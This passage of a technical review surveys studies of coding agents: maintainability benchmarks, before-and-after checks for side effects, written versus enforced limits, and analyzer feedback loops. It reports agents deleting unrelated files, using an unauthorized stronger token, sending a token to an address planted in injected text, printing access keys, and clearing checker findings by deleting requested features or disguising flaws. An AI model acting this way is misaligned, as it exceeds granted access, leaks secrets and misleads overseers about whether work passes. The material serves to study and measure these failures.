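The code started out better but generally still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with this prompt ended with better scores than it started with. The prompt also lists much of what the two measures count, so lower scores are weak evidence that the code became easier to extend. If the code had become easier to extend, the agents should have passed more of the later checkpoints, and they didn't. However, the longer list of instructions may have distracted them.

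### Direct requests for better code

SlopCodeBench's agents had to keep their code clean while adding features, whereas improving quality is the whole task in *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its 188 tasks come from improvements that developers had merged into popular Python projects. One is to add type annotations and documentation to a logging module without changing how it runs. The grading program first checks whether key behavior is preserved, then applies 92 static rules in five categories and calculates the change in the percentage of rules that the code meets.

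Agents often failed to meet even this first condition. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but only 70.0% of its valid outputs passed the behavior checks, compared with 64.8% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Code that an agent has tidied therefore needs tests as much as a new feature does.

Among the outputs that passed, Codex gained more than the human developers on coding style (2.0 points against 1.5), error handling (2.1 against 2.0) and use of libraries (1.6 against 1.1). All eight agent configurations gained less than the developers on control flow, at 0.0 to 1.3 points against 1.5. Control flow has 14 rules, each worth about 7 points, so a gain of 1.3 or 1.5 points means roughly one more rule met in every five revisions. The comparison also favors the developers, because Xue and colleagues kept only human changes that had raised the score. One control-flow rule limits cyclomatic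 complexity to 10, which an agent could meet by splitting functions, as in the late-fee example.

### Do static measures predict the next change?

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate at the next, and found almost no correlation (−0.02). The number of lines of code was a better predictor (−0.21). Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), and the number of lines correlated more strongly (0.50).

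The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem. This decline can't show whether the existing code made later changes harder, because the later requirements may be harder no matter who wrote that code. Separating the two causes requires the same later task on two versions of the code.

### CodeThread: the same task on agent and human code

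Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such pairs from existing benchmarks. Their method, CodeThread, has three steps:

1. A program deletes the bodies of the functions that a benchmark task concerns, leaving their names and parameters.
2. An agent writes the functions again from a detailed description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and has not already solved the benchmark task.
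3. The same agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once on its own version and once on the human original.

The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own code instead of human code:

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
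| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The second and fourth rows rest on very few tasks. FeatBench contributed 16, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points represents two tasks, and every difference in the Multilingual row represents one. Across all 406 tasks shared by the models, the published rates imply losses of 9.6 points for GLM, 6.2 each for Claude and MiniMax, and none for GPT-5, an average of 5.5. Refactoring tasks, which reorganize code, had a larger average loss (8.2 points) than bug fixes (4.1).

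Each agent had only one attempt per version, so chance decided some of the outcomes. In the full data, the two versions led to different results 454 times. The human version was the successful one in 64% of those cases, whereas chance alone would have produced a roughly even split.

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted which version would succeed. They compared the agent's rewritten functions with the human-written originals on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of logical lines, and Halstead volume, a measure of size based on operators and operands. None of the four had a detectable effect, but differences in input checking or error handling did. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed, rather than only the agent's, were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

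For example, the human code might raise an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's code silently uses an empty value. The existing tests don't cover the difference, but a later change may depend on it. Such differences explain only part of the loss. A language model examined failures on agent code and judged these and other changes in behavior directly responsible for 21% of them.

### SWE-Maintain: code that already fails earlier tests

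*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

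All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. The average loss was 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the later loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the agent's own code passed the tests for the earlier changes:

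| Agent's starting code | Later tasks | Change in new tasks solved | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Two-thirds of the later tasks started from code that was already broken, and the agents almost never repaired it. They had no access to the hidden tests and no instruction to look for old faults. In one sequence, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The function dropped the line endings when it split the string, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent found this function, copied the faulty logic and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

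The benchmark carries every change forward, including those that fail their tests. A project that runs its tests before merging would have rejected many of those failing changes, so the last row of the table is the closest to what a project would accept. In that row, the loss on new tasks was too small to distinguish from zero, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

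Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes in this group, including excess lines and cognitive complexity. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers' code. With 36 such failures, the analysis could have detected only a strong effect.

### Why the two paired studies disagree

Both studies find an overall loss of about 5.5 points, but for different reasons. CodeThread found the loss even though all the agent code had passed the existing tests. In SWE-Maintain, the loss nearly disappeared when the code passed its tests.

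Task size may explain much of the disagreement. Half of SWE-Maintain's repositories have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file. CodeThread's largest losses were on SWE-Bench Pro, where a later change involves about five files on average. On SWE-bench Verified, whose changes are also small, the average loss was 3.8 points, just inside SWE-Maintain's confidence interval.

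The two studies also used different tests. Pan and colleagues had reviewers confirm that every hidden test checks something the instructions require. Patel and colleagues used the benchmarks' own tests, which developers wrote to fit the human code. An agent's code could handle a missing value differently from the human code, meet every stated requirement, and still fail those tests later. Some of CodeThread's loss may therefore come from a mismatch with the tests more than from code that is hard to change.

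A third difference is how much the later task depends on the agent's code. In CodeThread, the agent has rewritten the functions that the task concerns. In SWE-Maintain, 78 of the 200 later changes don't touch any file that an earlier developer patch changed, so the quality of the earlier work may hardly matter. But Pan and colleagues found that agents did better on their own code when their earlier changes overlapped with the functions needed next, which counts against this explanation.

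The models also differed, and GPT-5 had no overall loss even in CodeThread. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### Later success as a check

The success of later changes measures maintainability more directly than any count of branches or duplicates, and it can reveal problems that static measures and current tests miss. In another SWE-Maintain sequence, the task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer defined a replacement for an outdated function name once, for the whole file. The agent replaced the name only where the current task used it. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. But later code in the project relied on the developer's definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version.

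But the result depends on which change comes next. If the project had never used the old name again, the agent's shortcut would have done no harm, so one follow-up task is weak evidence about a single patch. Measuring an average effect also takes many tasks. In SWE-Maintain's group with passing code, about one pair in seven had different outcomes. At that rate, an experiment needs roughly 450 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss at the usual significance level. Each pair requires two complete agent runs, whereas a linter takes seconds.

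The result also depends on who does the later work. In both paired studies, the model that wrote the agent code also had to extend it. GLM's large loss could mean that GLM writes code that is hard to extend, or that it is worse than other models at extending such code. Having each model extend every other model's code would separate these two explanations.

Agents did all the later work in these experiments. An agent can read a 240-line function in a moment and may handle it better than a tired programmer, but a person who knows the project may easily recover from an odd default value that misleads an agent. Pan and colleagues advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every agent change, which takes little effort and addresses the largest loss they measured. They also conclude that teams need not review agent code for style or structure to protect later maintenance. Their data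 support this only for small projects that agents will keep maintaining. The maintainers in METR's study, who have to work with the code themselves, rejected many patches because of style or structure.

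## Tests for side effects and out-of-scope changes

Maintenance experiments test the code an agent writes, but the agent can also change other parts of the system. For example, it might upgrade an image library while adding an invoice endpoint. A developer can look for such changes by comparing the whole system before and after the run.

### Comparing the system before and after

The comparison has five steps:

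1. A program that the agent can't alter records the starting state. For each file it stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes. It also records the installed packages and their versions, the rows in the database and the running processes.
2. The agent does its task. A network request may leave no trace on the machine, so all requests go through a proxy, an intermediate program that logs them.
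3. The recording program takes the same inventory again and lists the differences.
4. It removes differences that would have arisen without the agent, such as new log entries. Running an identical copy of the system without the agent reveals most of these.
5. It removes the changes on an allowlist, which is a list of what the task permits, and scores the rest.

The check can score a run by counting the remaining differences, or it can reject any run that has one. A plain count gives a deleted customer table the same weight as a forgotten text file, so a developer who uses a count also needs to weight the differences by severity. FrontierCode's scope limits are a simple version of this method that covers only files and lines.

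The benchmark AppWorld (2024) used an earlier design based on database state. It gives agents 750 tasks in a simulation of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, with 101 database tables. According to *ProST* (2025), the grading program checks the final state of the database against several assertions that people wrote for the task. An additional assertion can test for collateral damage. For example, if the task is to pay one friend, the assertion could require that the payments table has exactly one new row and that no unrelated table has changed.

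### An allowlist for the invoice task

Suppose the allowlist for the invoice task lets the agent edit `api/invoices.py` and add or edit tests. It permits no changes to packages, data or running processes. The agent does five things:

| Action | Recorded difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `get_invoice` to `api/invoices.py` | One edited file | Permitted |
| Adds a test | One new file | Permitted |
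| Upgrades the image library | New version in the dependency file and among the installed packages | Flagged, correctly |
| Moves `format_money` into a shared file and corrects the ten files that import it | One new file, 11 edited files | Flagged, wrongly |
| Turns off the login on a shared test server for ten minutes, then turns it on again | None | Missed |

The fourth action is good engineering. `format_money` was in `reports.py`, which already imports code from `api/invoices.py`. If each file imported the other, Python might fail to load them, so the agent moved the helper to a place both can use. The check records 12 violations for this move. If the agent had written the duplicate helper `cents_to_text` instead, the check would have recorded none, because that change stays inside a permitted file. Training an agent on this score would encourage duplication. A developer could reduce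 the problem by permitting edits that change only import lines, or by letting the agent ask for a wider allowlist before it makes the change.

The fifth action may have exposed customers' invoices for ten minutes, but the two inventories are identical. A log of every change made during the run would show the exposure. But the log would also include every scratch file the agent created and properly removed, so the developer would need a second allowlist for temporary changes.

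### SWE-Misbehavior's boundaries and rates

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* applies such comparisons to 7,427 small tasks from 115 Python repositories. The tasks cover code generation (completing one function), file management (deleting a file or moving a function to another file) and system interaction (running or testing a function). The paper tests three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model, and also tests Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the ten combinations of agent and model attempted 1,000 tasks.

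The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten:

| Violation | Code generation | File management | System interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended change to a function's text | 2.17–59.33% | 3.5–38.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed function signature | 0–3.33% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unrequested new file | 0–10.33% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79.0% |
| Change to an unrelated file | 0–3.17% | 0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
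| Unrequested deletion | 0–0.50% | 3.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Unneeded change to the environment | 0–10.00% | 1.0–15.5% | 0.5–53.0% |
| Resource exhaustion | 0–35.17% | 0–14.5% | 0–19.0% |

A signature is a function's name and parameters, on which other code depends. Agents rarely changed one.

In the first row, OpenHands with GPT-5 reworded a docstring that it should have left alone in 59.33% of code generation tasks. The check compares only the docstring, the description at the top of the function, because the agent has to write the function's body. The same configuration's 38% in file management is more serious. That figure averages four kinds of task, two of which only delete files. In the two that move a function, the function's text changed in 76% of cases. Some of those changes may have been necessary, for instance because the function used a name that existed only in its old file.

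Unrequested deletions were concentrated in tasks that asked the agent to remove a misplaced file. The researchers had put this file, which came from another repository, into a package where its imports no longer worked. smolagents with GPT-5 deleted at least one other file in 92% of these cases.

As with security scores, a low rate can mean that the agent did little. Agno with Gemini changed unrelated files in only 2% of system tasks, compared with 30% for OpenHands with the same model. But Agno failed 97.5% of those tasks, in many cases probably without running anything.

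### How violations were labelled

Ordinary programs detected the code and file violations. One parses the code and compares its imports, signatures and function text with the original. Another compares the sets of files. They ignore cache files and temporary files that the agent removed before finishing, so they would miss a change like the one to the test server.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the agents' logs for environment changes and for resource exhaustion, such as repeatedly running a test that had already passed. In a sample of 200 runs, its labels matched the majority verdict of three people on 92.5% of runs for environment changes and 93.5% for resource exhaustion, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only −0.01 and −0.02.

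Combined with the results for two other judging models, these figures imply that the people found one environment violation and three cases of resource exhaustion in the 200 runs. Gemini flagged 14 environment violations and 10 cases of resource exhaustion, and none of its flags matched theirs. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, but that doesn't make Gemini's flags more reliable. The peaks of 53% for environment changes and 35.17% for resource exhaustion are therefore weak evidence. The file and docstring rates don't have this problem.

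### Narrower tools and what they achieved

The researchers first tried to reduce violations with written rules, such as "do not modify unrelated files". With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average violation rate across all 11 measures rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands.

The paper's own method, Code-Kit, adds five narrow tools. One replaces the body of a single function and leaves its docstring and the rest of the file alone. Another lists every file that refers to a function. For each task, a separate model selects the tools and rules that the agent gets. With Code-Kit, the average rate fell by 52% to 6.1% in smolagents, and by 32% to 12.3% in OpenHands. With the Qwen model, the reductions were 12% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

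Only part of this improvement is a reduction in side effects. Two of the 11 measures, failing the task and failing to read the right files, account for more than half of the improvement in smolagents and about half in OpenHands. Unintended text changes fell from 11.9% to 0.3% in smolagents, partly because the tool for replacing function bodies can't change the docstring that the check compares.

The method also has drawbacks. Each task needs an extra call to the selecting model. With the Qwen model, the rate of resource exhaustion rose from 7.0% to 18.5% in smolagents and from 0.2% to 19.0% in OpenHands, although these figures come from the unreliable judge. OpenHands also kept its general file editor and command line, so the agent could still bypass the narrow tools.

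### Do written limits change what agents do?

Two experiments in 2026 examined written limits more closely. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, gave Claude Code ten small tasks in a web service of about 600 lines. In half of the main runs, the agent received an ordinary bug report or request, and in the other half a contract listing the files it could change, the commands it could run and the actions it must not take. A program then compared the changed files with each task's allowlist and checked for forbidden actions, such as changing a dependency.

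None of the 64 runs broke a limit, with or without a contract, so the results can't show whether contracts prevent violations. They also don't show that violations are very rare, because zero violations in 30 runs without a contract is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, even if the runs are independent. The ordinary requests also contained some hints about scope, and every agent had instructions not to install packages or use the network.

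The contract mainly changed the agents' reports. The share that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Runs with a contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Agents with a contract also wrote more thorough tests, which some of the model-based reviewers judged to go beyond the task. The allowlist permitted those tests, so they did not count as violations.

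Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a written limit with an enforced one. The written limit was a one-page rules file in the repository. The enforced limit was a filter between the agent and a simulated web service. The filter, which used no language model, blocked any request on a fixed list and logged the attempt. Four agents did ordinary programming tasks with and without the rules file, and three of them (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) also met four boundaries:

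- The proper address refuses a request, and an old address marked "do not use" would accept it.
- The agent's access token has expired, but a more powerful token lies in an unrelated file, and the documentation describes an administrator's command that deletes data.
- Text that the agent reads during the task tells it to send its token to another address.
- A file in the repository recommends an invented package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

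At the first three boundaries, a mistake in a script applied the filter to every run with the rules file and every run with no file. The results therefore show how often agents tried to cross, but not whether the rules file would have reduced successful crossings.

With the filter on, agents rarely tried to cross a boundary, doing so in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five of these runs used OpenCode, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. In a third set of 45 runs, the agents had a neutral file about as long as the rules file, and there was no filter. The same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of these runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of the 7. No agent deleted data, but in two runs an agent sent the token to the planted address. The package boundary had no filter in any condition. An agent added the invented package in one run of 45, and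 that run had the neutral file.

The rules file may have changed one behavior, OpenCode's use of the more powerful token at the second boundary. Without the file, OpenCode used that token in all five runs. With a rule against using credentials that the agent wasn't given, the token never reached the service, although the filter blocked one attempt to use it. Five runs per condition are too few to establish an effect.

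Those five uses without the rules file also show a gap in the filter, which was on at the time. The filter enforced every boundary on its list, which included the command that deletes data but not the use of someone else's credential. It therefore let through harmless-looking status requests that carried the wrong token.

Written rules can also cause out-of-scope changes. One line of the file required an idempotency key (a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request) on any operation that a client might retry. Codex made operations require a key even when the task didn't mention one, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file also required agents to implement exactly what was in each task, which conflicted with the idempotency rule on these tasks.

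More evidence for enforcement comes from ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in such files into automatic checks outside the model. Dhuri cites a compliance rate of 88.3% when those checks were used and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

### Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

Research on reinforcement learning raised the same problem before coding agents existed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to discourage side effects without listing every one. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

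total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. In their example, an agent should avoid breaking a vase while crossing a room but must break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The penalty therefore works without an allowlist that names breaking the eggs as a permitted change. However, a large enough task reward can also outweigh the penalty for serious damage.

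The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of the test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. Once the person eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Similarly, an agent working on a shared database could lower its penalty by blocking new customer orders.

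The baseline can instead be the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere but can create a reason to undo wanted effects. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have in the baseline.

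A before-and-after check can create the same incentive. Suppose an agent corrects a wrong invoice, and the system automatically queues a notice to the customer. If the allowlist covers only the invoice, deleting the notice improves the agent's score. Tests that run at the end would catch the agent undoing the correction, but they wouldn't catch it undoing useful consequences that nobody thought to test.

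Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the current state with a stepwise baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that will fall in two steps, the method also compares how the two states would develop if the agent then did nothing.

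The other choice is how to measure deviation from the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss, over all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach each state. Take a system with two files, each present or deleted, and no way to restore them. All four possible states are reachable while both files exist. Deleting one file makes two of the four unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting both makes three unreachable, for 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after deleting one file the agent has no reason to keep the other. If a backup exists and restoring it takes no effort, relative reachability gives no penalty.

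Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses a set of goals instead of states. It compares how well the agent could achieve each goal from the current state and from the baseline, then averages the absolute differences. It therefore penalizes increases as well as decreases, whereas relative reachability, in its usual form, penalizes only decreases. An agent that copied an administrator's token would incur a penalty because the token makes many goals easier to achieve.

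In small grid worlds, both measures avoided interference, undoing and indifference to the amount of damage when combined with the stepwise baseline. Nobody can calculate reachability over every state of a real codebase, but a developer can approximate it by giving irreversible changes more weight. Deleting a database without a backup would then count for much more than deleting a file that is in version control.

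### Effects outside the recorded environment

Every method in this section compares recorded states or events, so it can miss effects that aren't recorded. If an agent emails a customer, the machine can look the same afterwards. The proxy's log may show that a message went out, but not what the customer did after reading it. The same is true of an order placed with a supplier or a setting changed on another company's server. A comparison at the end of the run also misses a scheduled job that deletes files the next morning, unless the recording program lists scheduled jobs.

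An agent can do harm just by reading data, even if it changes nothing. In Dhuri's experiment, the test setup had accidentally left access keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys, which sent them to its model provider as part of the conversation. Comparing inventories of files, packages and data from before and after the run would not have revealed this.

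Developers can record some of these effects by replacing outside services with simulated ones, as AppWorld does. The check then covers everything the simulation represents, but a simulated mail server can't show how a real customer would react. For real services, limiting access beforehand is more reliable than looking for damage afterwards. An agent without network access can't email anyone, and an agent with a read-only database account can't delete a table. The invoice task needs neither permission, but a task such as sending out overdue notices requires the ability to send email.

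## Experiments in which agents see the check or are selected by it

Most of the accuracy studies applied a check to finished code. In practice, developers often give a check's findings to the agent or use its scores to choose among several solutions. Both practices leave the model unchanged but favor code that scores well, even when the score is wrong.

### How feedback loops and best-of-n selection work

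A feedback loop runs the analyzer again after each revision and stops when no findings remain or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

Suppose 100 invoice endpoints each have one flaw that the analyzer reports. In each round, the model repairs 60% of the endpoints that still have a finding, rewrites 10% so that the flaw remains but no longer matches a rule, and leaves 30% unchanged. After enough rounds, no endpoint has a finding, but about 14 are still flawed. If the model hid flaws as often as it repaired them, 50 would still be flawed, and the analyzer would still report nothing. The loop also doesn't address flaws the analyzer missed at the start, because the model gets no findings for them.

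In best-of-n selection, the model never receives a finding, so it can't tailor the code to one. The selected solution is one that the model would have written anyway. If all sixteen candidate endpoints lack the ownership check, the selected endpoint will lack it too.

Both methods need extra model calls. A loop with three revisions uses four calls, so a fair test compares it with the best of four samples rather than a single attempt. Few of the studies in Kadam's review made this comparison, so he ran one in October 2026.

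### Ten techniques with the same number of calls

Kadam tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, two of them versions of Google's Gemma 4. He gave the techniques equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 calls and ran every configuration three times. Two of the techniques, a feedback loop and best-of-n ranking, used the linter Pylint and the security tools Bandit and Safety, so the experiment compares two ways of applying the same analyzers. The held-out measures were cognitive complexity, two judging models from different companies, and the security benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench.

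The loop lowered the analyzers' issue counts significantly more than best-of-n did. It had no such advantage on the held-out measures, and a judge rated its code lower for every model. This is probably because a model that is given the text of a finding can make exactly the change that removes it, whereas best-of-n can only choose among complete solutions.

Best-of-n also matched or beat five other techniques in 13 to 16 of every 16 comparisons on the held-out measures. The five were asking for high-quality code, planning first, having the model criticize its own work, adding a reviewer agent, and retrieving relevant material. With only one call, asking for high-quality code or planning first increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models.

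The loop sometimes broke correct code. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with hidden tests, it lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 9.94 percentage points, despite a gate based on the public tests. Almost every technique lowered the scores of the two models that started at about 96%. Models may have memorized solutions to this old benchmark, so that any revision leads away from a correct answer. Or models that start near 100% may have far more room to get worse than to improve.

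On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that the HumanEval+ losses don't carry over to new problems, but the contest results had the widest margins of error, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

Best-of-n did not always preserve correctness either. On both Gemma models, the selected solutions passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew. With more samples, the ranking more often selected a wrong solution with a clean report.

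In a second experiment, Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one did better than a single call on the quality they target, but only one significantly beat best-of-n on that quality, and 22 were significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two significant wins in 66 comparisons.

These results make best-of-n a sensible baseline, but they don't prove that feedback is useless. Most of the tasks were single Python functions, and the 66 techniques were reimplementations on one mid-sized model. The iterative techniques stopped early and used about 60% of their allowed calls on average, so best-of-n had more computation. But a loop that stops because no findings remain couldn't have used the remaining calls.

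### Repairing a defect or deleting the feature

An agent in a loop with a checker can also clear a finding by deleting code that the developer asked for. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how often agents do this. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most of them broke project rules that general-purpose analyzers don't include, such as a ban on database code importing web code. She ran Claude Code five times on each pull request with each of three models. In one workflow, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems without help. In the other, a commercial checker called CodeAssure gave it findings that included the location of each defect and the goal of the repair.

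A scorer that does not use CodeAssure judged the results in three steps:

1. It looks for a pattern, specified before the experiment, that determines whether each planted defect is still present.
2. It checks that every file the pull request added, apart from tests, still exists and still contains code.
3. It counts the run as a repair only if both conditions hold. If the defects are gone but a file is missing or empty, it records a removed feature.

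Suppose the pull request adds `invoice_store.py`, which belongs to the database layer but imports a function from the web layer. Moving that function to a shared module would fix the problem. Deleting `invoice_store.py` would also remove the forbidden import, but the company would lose its invoice storage.

CodeAssure has its own deletion check, which alerts the agent when the agent has removed a new file. Wynter ran the workflow with this check on and off. The first percentage in each cell is the share of 125 runs in which the agent made a repair that also compiled and kept the feature, and the second is the share in which the agent removed the feature.

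| Model | No findings | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% / 10% | 54% / 15% | 69% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% / 25% | 70% / 23% | 90% / 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 93% / 0% |

If the scorer had checked only whether the defect was gone, Fable without findings would have scored 80% and ranked above Sonnet at 72%, even though Fable repaired no more than Sonnet and deleted more.

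The deletion check and the scorer both looked only at whole files, so they missed deletions within a file. In 21 Python runs across all the workflows, eight of them with the deletion check on, the agent kept the file but deleted the feature that the pull request had added, a validator for incoming data. Wynter found these deletions by inspecting the changes afterwards, and the repair rates in the table exclude them.

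Agents can also treat a list of findings as complete. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call. When it was given no findings, it fixed all four calls in every run.

The large gain from findings probably overstates what a typical team would get. Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops CodeAssure, and the checker was configured with the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke. It detected all 31 defects, while nine free analyzers without project-specific rules together detected 8. The agent with findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. The comparison with the deletion check on and off is cleaner because nothing else differed. The check raised the rate of working repairs by 15 points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet, while the 8-point gain for Fable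 was not statistically significant.

More general feedback helped much less. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the same pull requests without custom instructions, neither Haiku nor Sonnet made significantly more repairs than without help. The gain from CodeAssure therefore seems to depend on information about the project's rules, which Copilot had to infer.

### Findings that arrive while the model is writing

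Lunghi and colleagues tested Steering, a method that gives a model findings before it finishes the program. After each line, the harness runs Semgrep if the code so far is syntactically valid. For example, if the model writes a line that reads an XML file with Python's standard parser, Semgrep flags the line because a malicious file can exploit that parser. The harness then deletes the line and everything after it, adds the finding and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A related method, Comment, puts the finding in a code comment instead.

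The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, whose tasks all tend to trigger analyzer findings. FDSP is a repair loop that uses Bandit. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own code without an analyzer. A separate model judged whether programs worked and were secure.

| Method | Working and secure | Working | Secure | Output tokens, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
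| No guidance | 52.5% | 96.3% | 54.3% | 1 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 72.6% | 18.3 |

Steering produced a net gain of 12 points even though it broke some programs. Self-Refine gained nearly as much, so the analyzer was not essential to the improvement. Here the analyzer mainly reduced token use, to less than a tenth of Self-Refine's.

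This was the most favorable setting. Steering did not significantly raise the share of working, secure programs for DeepSeek on the other two benchmarks, or for either Qwen2.5 model on any of the three.

Results depended heavily on how much code the model had to change. Replacing the standard XML parser with a safer one takes a small substitution. With steering, DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2, while the larger Qwen model solved it in 9 and broke the program in 6. Removing `eval` is harder, because a program that used it to calculate a formula needs another way to interpret the formula. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke no programs, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. The counts of broken programs are upper limits, because when a program with several findings broke, the researchers counted the failure against every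 rule involved.

Models also followed findings that were wrong for the task, such as Semgrep's warning about the network setting that BaxBench servers need. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek, Steering lowered the share of working, secure servers from 38.9% to 28.6%.

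Many RiskyPy tasks call for requests to web addresses that the program determines as it runs. When Semgrep flagged such requests, DeepSeek kept them in 53% of cases, so an instruction to put the task first doesn't reliably protect behavior the task requires. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out findings that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest letting a model contest a finding if it can justify the flagged code from the task description.

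### Changing the analyzer in the loop

If the effect of feedback depends on the quality of the analyzer's findings, replacing the analyzer should change the result. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) compares analyzers using a different kind of model, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. An analyzer can therefore examine a rough version of the whole program while the model can still change it.

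The method pauses at several points and gives each remaining blank a placeholder name so that the analyzer can process the code. If the analyzer finds a dangerous call, the method turns that code back into blanks. If something is missing, such as a length check, the method inserts new blanks where it belongs. It also adds a hint to the prompt before the model continues filling in blanks.

The researchers tried four analyzers on 150 tasks, using separate tests to determine whether each program worked and was secure:

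| Analyzer | Secure | Secure and working | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | Timed out |
| Their own, for unfinished programs | 80.7% | 24.7% | 6% |

Bandit and Semgrep each added about 4 secure, working programs, too few to rule out chance, while the researchers' own analyzer added 15. That analyzer reuses detection rules from the other three, so its advantage probably comes from its ability to process unfinished code and locate the part that needs to change, rather than from better rules.

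The improvement in security was again much larger than the improvement in useful code. The share of programs that were secure but didn't work (the second column minus the third) rose from 40% without an analyzer to 56% with the researchers' own analyzer. On CWEval, by contrast, nearly all the additional secure programs also worked, and the share of secure, working programs rose from 12.0% to 34.3%.

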